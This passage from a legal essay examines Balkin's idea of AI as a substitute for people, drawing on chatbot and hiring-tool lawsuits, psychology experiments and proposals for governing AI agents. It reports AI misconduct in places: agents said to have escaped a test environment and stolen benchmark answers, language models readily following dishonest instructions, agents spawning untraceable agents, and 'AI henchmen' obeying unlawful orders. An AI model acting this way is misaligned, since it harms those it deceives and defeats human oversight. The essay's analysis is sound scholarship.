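Real disputes offer some evidence about the opportunism that Balkin predicted. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site said that customers could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused a refund, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

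In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal described this argument as treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

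The tribunal did not mention Balkin, so the comparison with his prediction is a matter of interpretation. The case fits his prediction in that Air Canada used a chatbot for customer service and then disowned what it told a customer. But the airline's argument also covered its human representatives, and the decision records no claim that the chatbot behaved unpredictably. The airline did not explain its position, so the case may only show that a company made a poor argument in a small dispute. The outcome fits Ayres and Balkin's approach better, because the tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care without considering the chatbot's intent.

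A lawsuit against Character.AI is closer to Balkin's prediction. A fourteen-year-old boy took his own life after forming an intense attachment to one of the company's chatbots. As Gervais and Nay recount, the defendants described the chatbot as a neutral tool that merely responded to its users, but also argued that its output was protected speech, so they sought legal protection for the output while denying responsibility for it. At an early stage, the court refused to treat the case as one about protected speech and focused on whether the chatbot's design had created an unreasonable risk. The link to Balkin is again an interpretation, and defendants of all kinds raise several defences at once.

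*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that does part of a recruiter's job. Derek Mobley claims Workday's screening tools discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court accepted that Workday could count as the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. The law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) says the court acted partly to avoid loopholes in liability.

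More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026, the company asked the judge to break up this group and opposed a wider class action that could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says each customer turns on and configures the tools. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and the court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

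In Balkin's terms, the case illustrates the problem of many hands better than opportunism about emergence, because Workday blames its customers' choices rather than the software's unpredictability. It may be right about some customers, since an employer that ignored the rankings would have made its own decisions.

The case also shows why it matters whether liability depends on intent. The age claim rests on "disparate impact", under which a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law does not give job applicants this protection, and HR Dive reports that the company cited two federal appeals courts that had agreed. The judge rejected the argument, and in July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court sides with Workday,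 applicants may have to prove intentional age discrimination by a system that has no intentions, which is the difficulty Ayres and Balkin described.

Some legislatures have passed laws to stop defendants from blaming their AI. California's Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. These laws suggest that legislators, like Balkin, expected defendants to blame their machines, but they don't show how often defendants do.

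The California law leaves other defences open. A defendant can still present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was at fault. If the injured cyclist sued the company that wrote the driverless car's braking software, the company could not argue that the car had acted on its own, but it could argue that the company that supplied the map was at fault.

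## How well does the idea stand up to criticism and evidence?

Laws like California's treat an AI system as something people use, and people are generally responsible for what they use. Some lawyers and engineers would go further and stop comparing machines with people altogether. They think calling machines "special-purpose human beings" encourages the confusion that lets defendants blame the machine.

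### The Android Fallacy

In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?* (2016), the law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart urge lawyers to reject "at all costs" the idea that robots are "just like people" and that a humanoid robot differs in any meaningful way from one of another shape. They call this idea the Android Fallacy.

Their reasoning starts from how judges handle something new, which is to compare it with something the law already covers. The comparison can then decide the case. Calo (2016), in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, gives the example of e-mail. The US Justice Department argued that an e-mail is like a postcard, which anyone who handles it can read, rather than a sealed letter. Some courts agreed and gave e-mail less protection against searches. Calo also cites a Stanford experiment in which changing a metaphor changed people's recommendations. The 485 subjects,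 who weren't judges, read about rising crime in an imaginary city. When the text called crime a virus, 56% of the recommendations were for more enforcement and the rest were for social reform. When it called crime a wild beast, 74% were for enforcement.

According to Herbert Burkert, who reviewed an early version of Richards and Smart's article for Jotwell, the android comparison might lead people to hold a robot's designers less responsible, because the more a robot looks and behaves like a human being, the more people are inclined to credit it with free will. Smart gave an engineer's account of how this begins. A robot's sensors pick up differences that people miss, such as half a degree of temperature or a slight change in the lighting. The robot then acts differently, and its behaviour looks capricious because nobody watching can see why. In Open Rights Group's 2012 interview *A really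 fancy hammer with a gun*, Smart said that robots are "always going to be tools", however sophisticated they become.

Balkin accepts much of this, since he too gives little weight to bodily form and wants lawyers to look for whoever deployed the machine. But he doubts that the law can ignore how people act on the comparison. People who confide in a talking device will keep doing so whatever judges call it. A regulator can forbid the manufacturer to exploit that habit without giving the device any rights or duties. Calo cites a similar reply from Kate Darling, that courts may someday have to acknowledge how people react to machines.

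Balkin can therefore describe the habit without endorsing it. But he does endorse some legal fictions, and the objection is stronger there. A court that imputes mens rea to a robot writes into its judgment the comparison that Richards and Smart want to keep out. Balkin can answer that the fiction is meant to hold the owner responsible, so it moves responsibility towards people, the opposite of what Burkert feared. That seems a good answer where lawyers are concerned, though the public may still fall for the homunculus fallacy. The objective standards that Balkin later proposed with Ayres carry less of this risk, because a court can ask whether a company acted reasonably without mentioning the machine's mind.

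Calling a machine a tool does not guarantee that its maker will be held responsible for it. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained to keep Perplexity's AI-enabled browser off its website, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports. The case turned on a federal computer crime statute that prohibits unauthorised access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, so treating the assistant as a tool shifted responsibility away from the company that built it. This may well be right for a shopper with a browser, and the court limited its ruling to the facts before it.

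Cofone (2018) argues in *Servers and Waiters* that it is a mistake to treat robots and AI agents as either tools or people. He would place them on a continuum between the two and assign rights and responsibilities according to their characteristics. This is close to Balkin's "halfway" status, but Cofone looks to the entity's characteristics, while Balkin looks to what people use it for. Perplexity's assistant, for example, might have the same characteristics in two lawsuits but stand in for a person in only one.

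Calo searched summaries of American cases for the word "robot" and found that judges also apply it to people, such as a witness whose testimony sounded mechanical. People who committed crimes under another's "robotic" control might escape punishment. In these cases, "robot" means something that looks and acts like a person but has no discretion. Ian Kerr, a Canadian scholar of law and technology, feared that doctors who work with AI might come to see themselves much the same way.

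### What happens to the doctor

Kerr (2018), in *AIs as Substitute Decision Makers*, applied Balkin's idea to medical diagnosis. In health care, a substitute decision-maker decides for a patient who can no longer do so. Kerr noticed that health providers were abandoning this arrangement in favour of helping such patients make their own choices. Doctors, by contrast, were moving from support towards substitution. Software had supported their decisions for years, and Kerr thought it was now more honest to say that in some specialties the software made them.

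Kerr, Michael Froomkin and Joelle Pineau had worked out how the law itself could speed this up. Suppose a program diagnoses some disease better than doctors do alone. Courts in malpractice cases compare a doctor's conduct with the accepted standard of care, so they will eventually expect doctors to use the program. Hospitals then come under legal and financial pressure to hand over the diagnosis entirely. After some years, most of the outcomes in medical databases come from the program's own diagnoses, and doctors find it hard to audit or even understand new ones. In Balkin's industrial examples, an employer chooses the machine because it is cheaper or less troublesome. Kerr's hospital may have little choice, because malpractice law, which is meant to protect patients from careless doctors, pushes it to replace them.

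Kerr then asked how this affects the doctors who remain. He borrowed the term "agentic shift" from Stanley Milgram, the psychologist who ran the obedience experiments, to describe people passing responsibility for an outcome to another agent. They then see themselves as carrying out somebody else's decision, which relieves them of moral strain. Kerr thought machine learning makes this shift more likely than older software did. When a machine that only follows its programming does something unexpected, it has malfunctioned. A learning system is supposed to go beyond its initial programming, so a surprising result can mean it is working as intended, and a doctor may take that result for the judgment of an independent mind.

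His own example was satellite navigation, which he first relied on while driving on the French motorways. He followed it even when it was plainly taking him the wrong way. He vowed to give it up when he got home to Canada, but kept using it, and his sense of direction got worse.

Kerr did not think every agentic shift is bad. Armies and companies depend on people carrying out decisions made higher up, and patients may gain from better diagnoses. He worried more about a reverse movement, the "autonomous shift", in which people get used to taking instructions from machines and start to regard them as authorities in their own right. He thought the same habit of mind led to the European Parliament's proposal to treat robots as "electronic persons". The European Commission later shelved the proposal.

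Kerr also argued that the idea of a substitute decision-maker stops being useful once people credit the machine with general intelligence or complete autonomy, and that it misleads when it hides the work of other people. He took the word "fauxtomation" from the writer Astra Taylor, who tells of a customer amazed that an app showed a takeaway order would be ready twenty minutes early. A worker behind the counter had sent the message. Medical AI similarly depends on researchers and practitioners who supply the data and train the algorithms. Balkin tells lawyers to look for the people who deploy a machine, but if a program misses tumours because somebody labelled the training scans badly, looking only at the hospital that deployed it would miss the source of the error.

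The warning about general intelligence holds up less well today than the one about labour. Kerr had in mind programs that did one narrow job, whereas a single model can now read a scan report, write software and interpret a contract. Such a model can still be a partial substitute, because a hospital may let it diagnose patients but not discharge them. However, the limits now come more from the role people give it than from what it can do.

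### Blame and dishonesty in the laboratory

Kerr called his claim about doctors a hypothesis, and a story about satellite navigation is weak evidence for it. Psychologists have tested parts of the underlying behaviour, although they did not set out to test Balkin's theory or Kerr's use of it.

For *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 undergraduates each spend about fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, the robot wrongly told each student that they had scored too low in a game to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 26 of the 40 students (65%) held the robot morally accountable to some degree. On average, the students held it more accountable than they would a vending machine, but less than they would a person.

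The result is a good illustration of the halfway status that Calo and Balkin described. But the study was small, tested students, and took place more than a decade ago, when few people had ever talked to a machine that answered sensibly. The 65% figure also does not show that responsibility moved from anyone to the machine, because a student can blame the robot and still blame the people who built it just as much.

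Nils Köbis and colleagues came closer to Kerr's concern in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), a *Nature* paper with thirteen studies and more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. If they gave it explicit rules, such as what to report when the die showed a three, about 75% were honest. If they only set a goal for it, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

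The participants seem to have found it easier to cheat when they did not have to spell out the lie. That resembles an agentic shift. It also resembles Balkin's opportunism, since someone who asked only for profit can later say that the machine chose how to get it. But the researchers measured what people told the machine to do, and a person may ask for a lie and still feel fully responsible for it. The participants also stood to gain from cheating, whereas a doctor who defers to a program usually gains nothing from a wrong diagnosis.

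In further studies, people gave written instructions to a language model or to another person. They did not always ask for more cheating when the agent was a machine. The larger difference was that the models were far more likely than the human agents to carry out a fully dishonest instruction. Adding a warning to the model's instructions reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may well be different today, but this is the result that most supports Balkin's idea. A clerk who is told to falsify a report can refuse, and an employer who replaces the clerk with a program that only writes reports may lose that check without considering it.

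### Replacing a person or creating a risk

Both experiments compare a machine with a person in the same role. In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski observes that lawmakers have largely stopped making this comparison. She writes that early discussions of AI law centred on the substitution effect, citing Balkin's 2015 essay. Scholars asked what happens to tort liability when software replaces a driver, or to justice when it replaces a judge. Regulators turned instead to risk regulation. Her examples are Singapore's model framework, a voluntary American framework and the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft when she wrote.

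Risk regulation tries to reduce harm across a whole population before it happens, usually under the supervision of an expert agency. As Kaminski describes it, developers must pay attention to their data, assess the system's likely impact, reduce the harms they find and perhaps disclose information to a regulator or auditor. She compares the harms of AI to environmental damage. They are hard to measure or trace to a cause, often spread across society, and sometimes only risks of future injury. A lawsuit by one injured person is poorly suited to harms with any of these features.

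Suppose 500 employers use a hiring program that marks down anyone who has taken two years off work. Each rejected applicant has lost one interview and probably cannot prove why. If we ask only whether each employer would have been liable for a human recruiter's decision, the answer will usually be no. A regulator could require the developer to test for the problem before selling the program. But an impact assessment would not compensate an applicant who did lose a job, and the comparison with a recruiter is still the better route to a remedy in that case. The two approaches mostly address different harms here, and an applicant would want both.

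Balkin's and Kaminski's approaches also overlap more than the contrast between them suggests. Kaminski's list of concerns that regulators share includes the fear that AI will remove discretion from decisions, erode human expertise and let people evade accountability. All three are problems that may arise when a machine replaces a person. Balkin had also moved towards Kaminski's subject by 2016, when he compared algorithmic harm to pollution. The idea of substitution is least useful where a machine does something no person did before. No salesman ever chose a different advertisement for each of a hundred million people, so there is no earlier human standard to apply.

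Kaminski criticizes regulators for choosing risk regulation, because she argues that in doing so they have already decided that people should use the technology and need only adjust it "at the edges". She also argues that risk regulation handles injuries to dignity, autonomy and equality poorly because they are hard to quantify. She would add elements of liability and more precautionary rules, including bans. The older question has an advantage here. Someone who asks what is lost when software replaces a judge may conclude that it should not replace the judge at all, whereas a developer filling in an impact assessment is unlikely to.

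### When the people behind the machine are not enough

Liability and risk regulation both impose duties on people and the organisations they run. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues think this may be inadequate for AI agents, which they define as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They propose that the law directly impose on these agents duties about as broad as people's, and require developers to build agents that rigorously obey them. An agent would serve its principal loyally but refuse illegal orders.

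O'Keefe and colleagues are most worried about government. The state and its officials are often immune from lawsuits, so the threat of liability does little to restrain them. At present, unlawful orders also depend on employees to carry them out, and some will refuse. A government staffed by what O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen" would not face that check. Like Balkin's robot soldier, an AI henchman is a substitute for a person. The soldier appeals to a government because losing it does little damage to political support, while the henchman appeals because it obeys. The dishonest reports in the Köbis experiments are a small-scale example of this danger.

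This proposal from O'Keefe and colleagues conflicts less than it first seems to with Balkin's view that the laws of robotics should bind people, not robots. They do not want engineers to hard-code a few fixed rules like Asimov's, because current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts. They also want their proposal to complement liability for principals. Since nobody can fine or imprison the agent, the duty would have to take effect through the requirement on how developers design it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives a reason for addressing the agent's conduct anyway, which is that its actions will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever legal status it has.

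Other legal scholars disagree about how far rules for human agents can help. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that act at great speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai (2026) objects to imposing rules for humans on software, and argues that ordinary software engineering already deals with several of the concerns, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent. If so, designers who want to could partly make up for a substitute's lack of conscience through the way they build it.

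A harder case for Balkin is an AI agent whose developer and deployer can't be identified. Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center examines this case in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She distinguishes it from deployments where one firm builds and runs the agent, and from those where the developer and deployer are separate but known. She tests five legal doctrines, including negligence, products liability and strict liability, and finds that all of them fail when neither party can be identified, because there is no one to bear the responsibility.

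Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describes how an AI agent could end up with nobody to hold responsible for it. The person who meant to supervise it may die or disappear. An agent may start other agents, which start others, until nobody can trace the last one to whoever created the first. Some people deliberately set agents loose, and some platforms already keep no activity logs and offer no way to shut an agent down. Pearson contrasts these cases with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and stole the answers to a benchmark from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face would have known whom to sue in that case.

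Rajagopalan argues that making the agent a legal person would not solve the problem. Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always with human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent given only personhood could be named in a lawsuit but would have no representative or assets. Gervais and Nay would also do without personhood, but their approach of attributing an agent's conduct to someone works only if there is someone to attribute it to. Argentina may soon test the alternative. According to Futurism, President Javier Milei's government has sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots, in which human shareholders are optional.

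Rajagopalan would borrow from the rules for ships, aircraft and driverless cars. Somebody would have to register each agent, show that there is money to pay for any harm it does, and keep records that let a court trace its actions. The agent would identify itself whenever it acted, and authorities could suspend it. Any law-abiding company could refuse to serve an unregistered agent, as it could a ship without a flag. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) contains a similar scheme, in which an agent cut off from its principal loses its authority when its credentials expire.

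These proposals keep Balkin's conclusion but give it a different basis. In 2015 he stated as fact that our interactions with robots "are interactions with the people who are deploying these new technologies". Rajagopalan treats this as something the law has to bring about, by refusing to let an agent operate until a responsible person has come forward. Pearson expects such a system to catch mainly the agents that were already fairly law-abiding, since others could run open-source models on private hardware or use stolen credentials. If an agent that evaded the system emptied someone's bank account, the victim would still have nobody to sue.
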